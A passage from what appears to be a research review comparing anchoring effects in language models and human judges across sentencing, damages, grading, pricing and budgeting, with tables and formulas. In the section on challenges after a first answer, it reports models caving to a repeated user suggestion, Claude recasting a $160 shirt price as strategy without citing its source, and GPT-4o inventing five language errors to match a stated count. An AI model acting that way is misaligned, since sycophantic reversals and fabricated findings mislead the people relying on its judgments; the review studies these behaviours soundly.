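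In an experiment with 30 cases, the researchers strengthened the plaintiff's side by changing the instructions for that role. Kimi-K2.5, which also played the judge, scored how closely each judgment matched the real court's. With a stronger plaintiff, the overall score rose from 5.47 to 5.82, and the score for the accuracy of the amounts from 4.73 to 4.90. A stronger defendant lowered the two scores to 4.91 and 4.27. The researchers did not vary the sum claimed or measure whether awards went up.

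The score for amounts can improve whether the model's awards rise or fall. If the real court had awarded 100,000 yuan, the match would improve if the model's award rose from 60,000 to 90,000 or fell from 140,000 to 110,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger plaintiff states the claims and remedies more clearly. They add that this fits evidence that plaintiffs' demands can act as anchors, and cite a study of Taiwan's courts. If the real judges followed the demands, a model could raise its score by repeating them, as with prison terms.

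Researchers could easily turn this simulation into an anchoring test by changing the claimed sum wherever it appears in the file and recording the award. They would have to choose the low claim carefully. Many courts can't award more than the plaintiff asks for, so a claim below the model's usual award would lower the award for a legal reason, and the result would look like anchoring.

### What earlier decisions do to the next one

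A judge who is shown an earlier award sees both a sum of money and the facts of another case. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied past decisions and past facts separately for a simpler kind of decision, whether to approve a refund or a similar request. The model saw a written policy, the request and three past cases. The researchers changed either the decisions recorded for the past cases or their facts, and left the request alone. They used 65 close calls under nine public policies. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each of these requests in some of four tries and denied it in others.

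In one request, a customer of Steam, an online game shop, wanted a refund because an update had removed a game's advertised multiplayer mode. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases involved the same complaint but weaker facts, such as 120 hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in one of six tries without past cases, in none when the past cases had been denied, and in all six when they had been approved. This is assimilation, because the decision moved towards the recorded outcomes while the facts of every case stayed the same.

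The facts of past cases can create a contrast with the current request. In a second set of past cases, the Steam customers had played for between 40 minutes and an hour and a half, which clearly entitled them to a refund. Three hours of play may look excessive by comparison. DeepSeek almost always denied the Steam request anyway, so that request can't show this effect, though the averages over all 65 requests can.

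| Decision recorded for the past cases | Approval rate when their facts supported approval | Approval rate when their facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Recorded approvals raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points compared with recorded denials. When no decisions were recorded, past cases that deserved approval lowered the rate by 26.2 points compared with those that deserved denial. For GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the same two effects were 32.7 and 21.0 points.

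In an accurate archive, strong cases are recorded as approved and weak ones as denied. The relevant comparison is then between 44.1% and 28.7%, a difference of only 15.4 points, because the contrast effect cancels much of the assimilation effect. A researcher who tested only accurate records would conclude that past cases have a modest influence and would miss these two large, opposing effects.

The contrast could be a sensible correction if the stronger past cases revealed something the request lacked, but then it should mainly affect requests that deserve denial. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policies alone. The contrast was about as large where they favoured approval (24.6 points) as where they favoured denial (23.3 points). This is evidence against the correction explanation, but it is not decisive because the margin of error on the difference is about 24 points either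 way. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether the stronger cases helped the model identify what the request lacked or only led it to apply a higher standard.

When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, with a margin of error that included zero. The contrast from the facts fell only from 29 points to 22, a drop that could be due to chance. The recorded decisions also had little effect on requests that weren't close calls. In another experiment, DeepSeek first decided three clear cases in the same conversation. Its approval rate was then 9.4 points lower after three approvals than after three denials. This also points towards contrast, although the margin of error again included zero. The judges who sentenced two defendants in a row showed assimilation instead.

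Something similar could happen with damages. A model that reads about a $2 million award for a paralysed plaintiff might recommend an amount closer to $2 million, but it might also treat the present plaintiff's broken leg as minor. The effects will probably differ in size from those on approvals, because an award can change by a small amount and an approval is either given or refused. Real injury cases are also rarely near-copies of each other, so the effect of an earlier award may be closer to the 9-point effect than to the 43-point one. A test on damages should vary the earlier award and the earlier injury separately.

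### Earlier scores on the same piece of work

Appeal courts and budget committees often review a figure that someone else has already set for the same case. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with language models as graders in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In the first condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third added that note, the number of the attempt and a score from an earlier evaluation. Of the 192,000 evaluations, 185,271 produced a usable score.

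The earlier scores were random numbers between 0 and 3.99, unrelated to the text, but the models could not detect this. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Scores fell by between 0.025 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.706 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The eighth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear change.

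Every earlier score was a fail, so these reductions don't isolate the effect of the number. A grader told that a text has already failed may look harder for faults, whatever the score was. A follow-up test with GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing supports this reading. The average score was 5.00 without a note, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with an earlier score. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference to the first digit of the new one.

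The earlier score itself did affect GPT-4.1's new score for a summary of a text about relativity. When the researchers kept the attempt number the same and varied only the earlier score, each additional point raised the new score by about 0.27 points, which is comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27. This is the study's cleanest evidence of numeric anchoring, although it comes from one text and one model.

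Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested categories instead of scores, using 441 messages that a company had checked for prohibited content. An earlier classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it reviewed the messages without the earlier label and 11.3% when it was given the label and the attached note. For the other messages, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

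This finding has a good chance of carrying over to legal and budget work, where the situation is nearly the same. A court that asks a model to check a draft award would normally include the draft. If the model behaves like GPT-4.1, it will catch fewer mistakes than if it had assessed the case from scratch. Tests of anchoring should compare a high earlier figure with a low one, because comparing an earlier figure with none mixes the effect of the number with the effect of learning that somebody has already decided.

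### Suggested prices

As with damages, the facts about a product support a range of defensible prices, not a single correct one. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. They gave the models the shirt's production cost of $12, the company's target gross margin of at least 50% to 60%, and the $40 to $95 price range of comparable shirts. Without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

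The researchers then added one sentence that suggested a price and named a source, such as an intern, the user's manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. They tested eight prices and seven sources, with 300 runs of each combination. The table shows anchoring indices calculated from their mean results, pooled over all the sources.

| Low and high suggestions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
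| About 20% from the model's usual price | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| About 55% from the model's usual price | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| $10 and $160 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Both models gave less weight to a suggestion the further it lay from their own price, but a larger suggestion could still raise the price more. Claude's average price rose by $6.41 after a suggestion of $78 and by $5.40 after one of $100, while GPT's rose by $11.42 after $70 and by $17.76 after $90. GPT's increase was smaller at $160 than at $90, and only $5.55 at $1,000. A seller who wanted the highest price from GPT would do best with a high but not extreme suggestion. Similarly, some mock jurors awarded less after a demand they considered excessive.

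The source of a suggestion affected both models. With the two nearest suggestions, Claude's index was 0.63 when they came from McKinsey and 0.30 when they came from an intern, while GPT's was 0.81 and 0.52. Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe GPT as less consistent about sources, partly because high suggestions from all seven sources raised its price by about $11. GPT's differences between sources appear mainly with low suggestions, where McKinsey's lowered the price by $7.60 and the intern's by $0.66. These gaps resemble source selectivity, but even the intern worked for the company and might have known something relevant, so they don't show how either model would treat a random number.

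Both models gave a figure from an unnamed "previous analysis" far more weight than one from an intern. Its anchoring index was 0.58, compared with 0.80 for a figure from McKinsey. This result is relevant to court files and budget papers, which often contain unexplained figures.

When an intern suggested $58, GPT's own median price, the average recommendation rose by about $6, to $63. A simple pull towards the suggested number doesn't explain this rise. GPT may have treated an intern's figure as too low, or any mention of a suggestion may have raised its prices. The second possibility doesn't affect the indices above because they compare high suggestions with low ones.

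### A suggestion after the first answer

The suggestion had the largest effects when it came after the model had already recommended a price. The researchers asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then repeated the suggestion and its source. Claude adopted the $78 suggestion exactly in 14.8% of runs when it came before the first answer, and in 97.5% after a single challenge. GPT adopted its equivalent suggestion, $70, in 7.0% of runs when it came before the first answer, 32.1% after one challenge and 68.1% after up to five.

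Claude eventually accepted even $160 in 83.4% of conversations, though only 13.0% ended at $10, which is less than the shirt cost to make. In one conversation, it first recommended $48, calling it a competitive price for a premium basic shirt. After the user mentioned that an intern had suggested $160, Claude described the same shirt as a luxury product and called $160 the better strategy. The second answer gave reasons for $160 but did not indicate where the number came from.

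Some of this is sycophancy rather than anchoring, because "Are you sure?" signals that the user is unhappy with the answer, and "In fact" presents the suggestion as a correction. Every challenge also repeated the number, so the results don't show how often Claude would have changed its price if asked only "Are you sure?"

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, found that models similarly fit details to a stated number. Yang asked six models to find language errors in 123 short passages and told them to expect either two more or two fewer errors than the true count. The four GPT and Claude models changed their reported count by 82% to 94% of the difference, while the two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one genuine error when given no number. When told there were six, it listed the same error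 and invented five more. The prompt stated the number as a fact and told the model to find that many errors, so Yang accepts that the models may just have been following instructions. A model that drafts an award under several headings might also choose amounts that add up to the claimed total. A test could detect this by recording the amount under each heading.

### Models that did not move

In *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025), five models set the launch price of a smartwatch after seeing a low or a high number, with 20 runs each. The anchoring index was 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same price in every run, whichever number they had seen.

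That result comes from one product, so it may not show complete resistance. Shops favour certain prices, and a model that answers $199 may switch to the next familiar price only if the anchor has a strong effect. A weaker effect would not show up in the answers. Testing 20 products once each would have been more informative. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also found that Gemini 3 Flash hardly responded to suggested prices, but they left it out of their main analysis because its answers were unstable.

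The anchor in a negotiation, like a plaintiff's demand, comes from someone with an interest in the result. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told models playing sellers to use anchoring in simulated price negotiations and found that it influenced the outcome. Models that reason at length before answering were less affected.

Together with the T-shirt results, this makes it likely that a moderate demand from a credible source would change many models' damages awards, since those awards also leave room for judgment. It is less clear that models would dismiss an extreme demand. The T-shirt file contained a production cost and competitors' prices, which made it clear that $10 and $160 were unreasonable, but a file on pain and suffering has no comparable figures to limit the award. Cohen and Hage-Youssef report that a less informative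 product file changed little, which is some evidence that this difference may matter little. However, they tested those files only with moderate suggestions, and even the least informative file included production costs and competitors' prices.

### What a budget task looks like

A budget adds a constraint that prices and damages lack, because money for one purpose is no longer available for another. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects and a planner decides which ones to fund. They gave models 24 real sets of votes. Each had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. If $P$ is the list of projects and $\beta$ the budget, the planner has to find the selection $W$ that solves

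$$\max_{W \subseteq P} \sum_i u_i(W) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(W) \le \beta$$

where $u_i(W)$ is the benefit of the selection to voter $i$, for example the number of funded projects that the voter supported.

A standard method is to rank projects by votes per dollar and fund them in that order, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. In an invented example with a budget of $400,000, a library extension costs $100,000 and has 30 votes, a park costs $200,000 and has 50, and security cameras cost $150,000 and have 24. This method funds the library first and the park second. The cameras would bring the total to $450,000, so they get nothing. Damle and Faltings compared the models' selections with those of this method.

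This task could test the effect of an irrelevant anchor unusually clearly, because the votes and costs fully determine the best selection. A researcher could add a sentence saying that the city spent $150,000 on cameras last year. This wouldn't change the votes or costs, so a model that then funded the cameras instead of the library would be making a mistake under the task's rules. The test would only detect changes large enough to replace one project with another, though, because the planner can't fund part of a project.

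### A test that changes only last year's figure

Most public budgets divide money between services instead of choosing whole projects. Suppose an invented town has $60 million for libraries, parks, roads, social care and the fire service. The file describes each service's needs and expected costs, and the model recommends five amounts that add up to the total. One version lists last year's library funding as $8 million, another lists it as $12 million, and a third omits it. If the median recommendation for the libraries is $9.2 million in the first version and $10.8 million in the second, the anchoring index is 1.6/4, or 0.4. The index measures how much weight the model gives to last year's figure but doesn't show whether that weight is justified.

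It is hard to change only last year's budget figure, because other details in the file depend on it. If the file lists librarians whose salaries came to $9 million, last year's library budget cannot have been $8 million, and the model might react to the contradiction. The researchers would therefore describe only the coming year's needs. They would also give last year's figure for the libraries alone, because if they listed all five services with a constant total, raising the libraries' figure would mean lowering another, which would change two anchors at once. Similarly, if the model cuts the parks budget to pay for a larger library budget, the cut is part of the same effect and not a second finding.

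As in the proposed sentencing experiment, the researchers would use many different towns and add versions that describe the two figures as random.

Even a moderate index could matter more for budgets than for damages, because this year's recommendation becomes next year's anchor. If $N$ is the amount the model would recommend without an anchor, $B_t$ the budget in year $t$ and $\alpha$ the index, then under stable conditions

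$$B_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)N + \alpha B_t$$

and an initial excess shrinks to a fraction $\alpha^t$ of its size after $t$ years. With an index of 0.4, a service that once received $1 million too much would still receive $64,000 too much after three years. With an index of 0.8, it would be $512,000. This assumes that the town adopts every recommendation and that the pull stays the same at every distance, whereas the T-shirt results suggest that it weakens for larger gaps.

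The T-shirt experiment also gives a reason to test timing. In further runs, the model would first recommend a budget without knowing last year's figure. The researchers would then ask "Are you sure?", mention last year's figure in a neutral sentence, or do both. If the recommendation changed as often after the question alone as after the question with the figure, the cause would be sycophancy rather than the number.

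## How large the effect is in models and in human judges

The anchoring index puts results measured in months, dollars and scores on a common scale. The table lists human and model results that fit on this scale. The sample sizes in the first two rows come from *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many studies.

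| Who answered | Task and source of the number | Low and high anchor | Mean answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 junior lawyers | Shoplifting, dice total as the prosecutor's demand | 3 and 9 months | 5.28 and 7.81 months | 0.42 |
| 39 judges and prosecutors | Shoplifting, demand described as random | 3 and 9 months | About 4 and 6 months | 0.33 |
| Experienced judges | Rape, demand from a computer science student | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months apart | 0.36 |
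| About 320 law students | Manslaughter, prosecutor's demand, with the defence at 75 months | 105 and 153 months | 88.7 and 102.8 months | 0.29 |
| About 60 students as mock jurors | Injury, cost of renovating the courtroom | $50,000 and $1.5 million | $80,117 and $350,567 | 0.19 |
| Ohio judges | Lost arm, award on a television show | $150,000 and $10 million | $500,000 and $1 million (medians) | 0.05 |
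| Jev, 1,000 responses | Shoplifting, dice total before the case | 3 and 9 months | 6.248 and 6.550 months | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | Score for one summary, random earlier score | Range from 0 to 3.99 points | 0.27 points higher per extra point | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | T-shirt price, suggested price | About 20% either side of $65 | Pooled over seven sources | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | T-shirt price, suggested price | About 20% either side of $58 | Pooled over seven sources | 0.69 |
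| Five models, 20 runs per anchor | Smartwatch price | A low and a high number | Identical in every run for three models | 0 to 0.13 |

The human results range from 0.05 to 0.42 and the model results from 0 to 0.69, so the table doesn't show that anchors generally affect models more or less than people. The two highest indices are for shop prices, where a moderate suggestion from a colleague or consultant may well be informative. Only one model result concerns a legal decision.

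Jev and the Ohio judges have the same index, but the judges' median award doubled, while Jev's sentence grew by less than 5%. The judges' index is low because their two anchors were nearly $10 million apart. On the logarithmic scale, the index is 0.17 for the Ohio judges, 0.04 for Jev and 0.36 for the lawyers who rolled dice.

### How comparable the two dice experiments are

The shoplifting case with dice totals of 3 and 9 allows the closest comparison between people and a model. The total affected the lawyers about eight times as much as it affected Jev, but that ratio is very imprecise. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate a standardised effect size of 0.80 for the lawyers. Since the two groups' average sentences differed by 2.53 months, this implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 months. With 26 lawyers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 months either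 way. The lawyers' index could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, and the effect on them could be from about three to about fourteen times as large as the effect on Jev.

Jev's scale also ran only from 3 to 9 months, whereas the lawyers' sentences, according to Englich, ranged from 1 to 12 months. If the lawyers' sentences followed a bell curve with the published means and a standard deviation of 3.2 months, moving every sentence outside Jev's range to the nearest end of it would make the two means roughly 5.5 and 7.1 months. The index would then fall from 0.42 to about 0.27. On these assumptions, the shorter scale explains less than half of the gap between the lawyers and Jev. Lawyers who saw such a scale might also have answered differently.

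The procedure could explain much of the rest, because Jev's prompt only mentioned the total in passing. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from across anchoring research, found a large average effect, but weaker or no effects for numbers that were random, that people only saw in passing, or that measured something other than the quantity to be judged. All three conditions applied to Jev's dice total. The lawyers' total was also random, but the experiment presented it as a prosecutor's demand in months and made them evaluate it. Lawyers who read Jev's prompt might therefore have ignored the dice too. A fair comparison would give Jev and the lawyers the same prompt and the same scale.

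Jev may also have known the German study from its training data, and rewriting a familiar problem can change its answers. In another experiment, Imperatrice and colleagues had Jev choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, described either as gains or as losses. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev gave to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points in the well-known version of the problem, but lowered it by 11 points in the rewritten version. Rewriting the shoplifting case could similarly make the anchoring effect larger or smaller, or reverse its direction.

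### Why standardised effect sizes mislead

Psychologists often report Cohen's d instead of an anchoring index. On that measure the comparison reverses, and Jev appears far more susceptible than the lawyers.

Imperatrice and colleagues do not report d, but it follows from their confidence interval of 0.287 to 0.318 months. Half the width of this interval is 0.0155 months. Because they allowed for all 55 possible comparisons between eleven dice totals, this half-width equals 3.32 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. With 500 responses per total, the standard error $SE$, the standard deviation $s$ and the effect size $d$ are

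$$SE = \frac{0.0155}{3.32} \approx 0.0047, \qquad s = \frac{SE}{\sqrt{2/500}} \approx 0.074, \qquad d = \frac{0.302}{s} \approx 4.1$$

The anchor moved Jev's recommended sentence by nine days and the lawyers' by eleven weeks. Jev's d is still about five times the lawyers' 0.80, because d divides the shift by the spread of the responses. Jev's responses to the same prompt typically differed by about two days, while the lawyers disagreed by months.

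Cohen's d measures how easily one can tell two groups of answers apart. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Jev response after a 9 gives a longer sentence than one after a 3 in 99.8% of pairs, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Cohen's d is useful for deciding how many responses an experiment needs, but a defendant cares about how many days the anchor adds to the sentence.

The lawyers' spread reflects disagreement between people, while Jev's reflects small variations in one system's repeated answers to the same question. Dividing both shifts by the lawyers' standard deviation allows a fair comparison. The results, 0.80 for the lawyers and about 0.10 for Jev, agree much better with the anchoring index.

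### The average effect in legal experiments

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 were legal professionals or law students. The average d was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.12) in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, and 0.58 (0.44 to 0.73) in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor. The high-versus-low average is close to the 0.83 that *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports across all fields with a nearly identical measure.

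The effect should be larger in the first kind of study, because a low and a high anchor can pull the two groups in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues also suggest that people without an anchor think of their own numbers, which would make their answers vary more and so reduce d.

The researchers also tested whether features of the experiments explained the size of the effect.

| Experiments | High against low anchor (d) | Anchor against none (d) |
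|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| With a comparative question | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| Without a comparative question | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Civil cases | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Criminal cases | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Irrelevant anchor | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Figure from one of the parties | 1.08 | 0.57 |

None of these differences reached statistical significance. Professionals showed slightly weaker anchoring in both kinds of study, so the common claim that expertise doesn't reduce anchoring seems a little too strong. But professionals and lay participants mostly took part in different experiments, so differences between the cases could also explain the gap.

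The comparative question made a visible difference only in studies with two anchors. This makes it less likely that the dice result came mainly from asking the lawyers whether the demand was too high, but doesn't rule it out.

The irrelevant anchors include inadmissible settlement offers, which are informative, as well as the cost of courtroom renovations. The figures for this category therefore don't isolate how much random numbers influence people.

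A plaintiff's demand had a stronger effect than other anchors when researchers compared it with no anchor (d = 0.82). Damage caps also had a large average effect (0.99), but this average came from only five results. The highest anchors had an average effect of 0.19 in studies with a group that saw no anchor, again from five results. That fits the experiments in which plaintiffs gained little from an absurd demand.

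The averages appear to be too high. Studies with small samples tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small studies that found no effect stayed unpublished. A standard correction called trim-and-fill estimates how many such results are missing and adds them to the calculation. It added 14 results to each group and reduced the averages from 0.91 to 0.62 and from 0.58 to 0.40. If the dice study overestimates the effect on lawyers by the same proportion, its index would be about 0.29 instead of 0.42.

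The correction is uncertain. Bystranowski and colleagues note that such methods work poorly when the true effects differ between studies, as they probably do here. The ten unpublished results that compared an anchor with no anchor also had a slightly larger average effect than the published ones (0.73 against 0.54), whereas publication bias would make the published effects larger.

These averages can't go into the first table, because the anchors and answers can't be recovered from d. A study with a d of 0.9 could have an anchoring index of 0.05 or 0.5, depending on how far apart the anchors were and how much the participants' answers varied.

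### People and models on the same cases

Three studies gave the same cases to people and language models. None varied a suggested sentence or award, so they can't show whether people or models are more susceptible to anchoring, but each shows something about how models respond to a case file.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the models came closer to the average of 123 retired judges than the judges themselves did, so the models' sentences were probably not far from the judges' views. This does not show how the models would have reacted to a demand for ten years. Some of the prompts were also "few-shot", meaning they contained worked examples. If those examples included prison terms, the models were given numbers that the judges may not have seen, and part of the agreement could come from those numbers. Running the same prompts with longer prison terms in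 the examples would test this.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal, varying whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, as had students in an earlier run of the experiment. The 31 federal judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried changing the prompt to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but failed.

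This is little evidence about numeric anchoring, however, because a sympathetic description appeals to a judge's feelings, while a prosecutor's demand suggests an answer that a model can copy. GPT-4o's close attention to precedent could even make it more easily swayed by an official-looking figure. The comparison with the judges is also less reliable than it sounds, because the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, leaving about eight for each.

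*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It tested whether the order of evidence changes a judgment, using six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, each gave 720 ratings of the defendant's guilt, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. In half the trials, participants also gave a first rating after reading only the first part.

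| Who answered | Incriminating part first, one rating | Incriminating part first, two ratings | Incriminating part last, one rating | Incriminating part last, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher final ratings when the incriminating part came last. The average difference was 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for the newer GPT-5.2.

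The first rating is the part of this experiment most like an anchor, because it gives participants a number before their final answer. If it worked as an anchor, the final rating should move towards it. People who read the incriminating part first presumably gave a high first rating, which should have raised their final rating above that of people who rated the case only once, but their final rating was 0.54 points lower. When the innocent explanation came first, the final rating was 0.39 points higher, which is also the opposite of an anchoring effect. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both orders, and GPT-5.2's rose only when the incriminating part came last. A number that people or models produce themselves halfway through a case may have a different effect from one that somebody else suggests. Participants also received new evidence between the two ratings, which gave them a good reason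 to change their minds.

The results also show how standardised measures can mislead. GPT-5.2's order effect was about a third of the human one, but its F statistic, which compares a difference with the remaining variation in the answers, was higher (71 against 54). GPT-5.2 gave very similar ratings each time it read the same case, so even a small shift was large relative to that variation.

### Why consistent answers can still be biased

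*Comparing AI and Human judges* found that language models recommended similar sentences from run to run, and that different models largely agreed. This consistency often makes models look more reliable than judges, even though their answers can all contain the same error.

Errors made by different judges partly cancel out, but errors caused by anchors that all pull in the same direction do not. In an invented court, ten judges hear 1,000 cases in which the prosecutor always asks for 12 months more than the facts justify. One judge ignores the demand, another moves 70% of the way towards it, and the average is 35%. The demand therefore adds between 0 and 8.4 months to a sentence, with an average of 4.2. Some judges are also harsher or more lenient in general, and these differences even out over many cases, but the extra 4.2 months remain.

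If one model with an index of 0.05, as Jev had for dice, replaced the ten judges, each defendant would serve 0.6 months too long, a much smaller error than the human court's. With an index of 0.69, as GPT-5.4 Mini had for T-shirt prices, each would serve about 8.3 months too long, and there would be no lenient judge to lower the average. The choice of model therefore matters far more than the choice of one judge among ten.

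Even if judges' errors cancel out across a court, the defendant who gets the harshest judge is no better off, so equal treatment is a real advantage of using one model. But disagreement between judges also helps reveal mistakes, because a defence lawyer can point to shorter sentences for similar crimes and an appeal court can compare decisions. If one model has added the same eight months to every comparable case, comparing them won't reveal the error. A second opinion from the same model would contain the same error, and agreement between different models is reassuring only if they don't share the bias.

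If the irrelevant number varies randomly from case to case, as a dice roll does, the average sentence may stay about right even when the model is strongly anchored. But some defendants will serve too long and others too little. The average becomes wrong when the numbers are biased in one direction, as prosecutors' demands usually are.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly contrast judges, whose predictions vary with noise such as fatigue, with risk assessment tools, which use only the recorded facts. These tools have fixed inputs, so a dice total can't affect the result unless the designers include it as an input. A language model takes the whole file as input, so it can give weight to an irrelevant number in every case where one appears.

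Models aren't always consistent, either. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in a job discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, although nobody had suggested a figure. ChatGPT 5 Thinking's ranged from $8 million to $35 million. Each model answered each version of the case only ten times, and part of the range may come from a change in the employer's prestige between versions. Still, an award based on a single answer could be millions of dollars higher or lower by chance. A court could reduce this variation by averaging many answers, but that would not remove the effect of a demand in the prompt.

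## When a suggested figure is legitimate information

Whether a court should try to remove the effect of a demand depends on what the person who made it knew. A prosecutor has usually read the file and seen many similar cases, so a judge who ignores the demand may lose useful information. How far an informed figure should move a judgment can be calculated with a statistical formula, and both people and models can be compared with the result.

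### How far a judge should move

Suppose that a burglary has a right sentence, and that the judge's own estimate of it, $m$, is typically wrong by $s$ months (the standard deviation of the error). The prosecutor's demand provides another estimate. Prosecutors tend to ask for too much, so the judge first subtracts the usual inflation. The corrected demand, $a$, is typically wrong by $t$ months. The judge then moves a fraction $w$ of the way from one estimate to the other:

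$$x = m + w(a - m)$$

If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the sentence is $(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2 t^2$, which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2}$$

Suppose a judge who would give 24 months hears a prosecutor demand 42. If prosecutors usually add 6 months, the corrected demand is 36. With typical errors of 6 months for the judge and 8 for the corrected demand, the demand's weight is 6²/(6² + 8²), or 0.36, and the sentence should be 24 + 0.36 × 12, or 28.3 months. The typical error of that sentence is 4.8 months, compared with 6 if the judge ignores the demand.

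The weight would also be this judge's anchoring index in an experiment, because each extra month demanded adds 0.36 months to the sentence. A moderate index can therefore come from good reasoning. The German judges who heard a computer science student's demand also had an index of 0.36, but a student's figure deserves much less weight. If it were typically wrong by 24 months, the right weight would be 0.06.

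A judge who forgets to subtract the inflation would give 30.5 months but have the same index of 0.36, so the mistake shows up only in the average sentence. Corrected demands are too low about as often as they are too high, so a judge who corrects them properly gives the same average sentence with demands as without. Researchers can check for the mistake by including a version without a demand, provided that the demands in the other versions are as inflated as real ones.

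The weight changes if the judge and the prosecutor make the same mistakes. With a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{s^2 - \rho s t}{s^2 + t^2 - 2\rho s t}$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.75 makes $\rho s t$ equal to 36, the same as $s^2$, and the weight falls to 0. This happens when the prosecutor misreads the file in the same way as the judge and then adds unrelated mistakes. Such a demand gives the judge no new information, so the sentence should stay at 24 months even if the prosecutor is competent and honest.

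A prosecutor's demand can still be informative when the prosecutor and the judge have read the same file. If their estimates were equally accurate, the weight on the demand would be one half for any correlation below 1, because the judge would have no reason to prefer either estimate.

An implausible demand deserves less weight than the basic formula gives it, because the formula treats every demand as a sincere estimate. Suppose that 5% of demands carry no information and could fall anywhere between 0 and 120 months, and that errors are independent. A corrected demand 12 months above the judge's estimate is still almost certainly sincere, so its weight is 0.35 and the judge should add about four months. A demand 40 months above has only about a 3% chance of being sincere, so its weight falls to 0.01 and the judge should add less than half a month. Jurors who dismiss an outrageous demand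 are therefore reacting in the right direction.

Nobody knows $s$ and $t$ for real judges, so the formula can't show whether an index of 0.3 in a particular court is too high. But it does predict what should raise or lower the index, and researchers can test those predictions.

### Whether following a demand is a bias

Lin and colleagues described Chinese courts' adherence to the procuratorate's recommendations as a cognitive bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues against using that label for people who take advice from a computer program. He discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. Most of them saw a program's prediction first. The researchers told them that the program was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but in the second experiment its real accuracy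 was about 60%.

When the program was wrong, the workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who worked alone. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of harmful anchoring. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided these errors only by ignoring the program completely, and that those who saw its predictions did better whenever it was right.

A rough calculation supports him. It assumes that a worker alone is right 60% of the time and makes errors independently of the program. If the program were 85% accurate, it would be right in 79% of their disagreements. With its real accuracy of 60%, it would be right in half of them. Following the program was sensible given the incorrect information the workers had received.

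Collins adds that people often move too little towards good advice. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI system usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Moving too little is also an error under the formula. If a guideline were typically wrong by only 3 months, the judge in the example should move 80% of the way to it, and an index of 0.4 would be too low.

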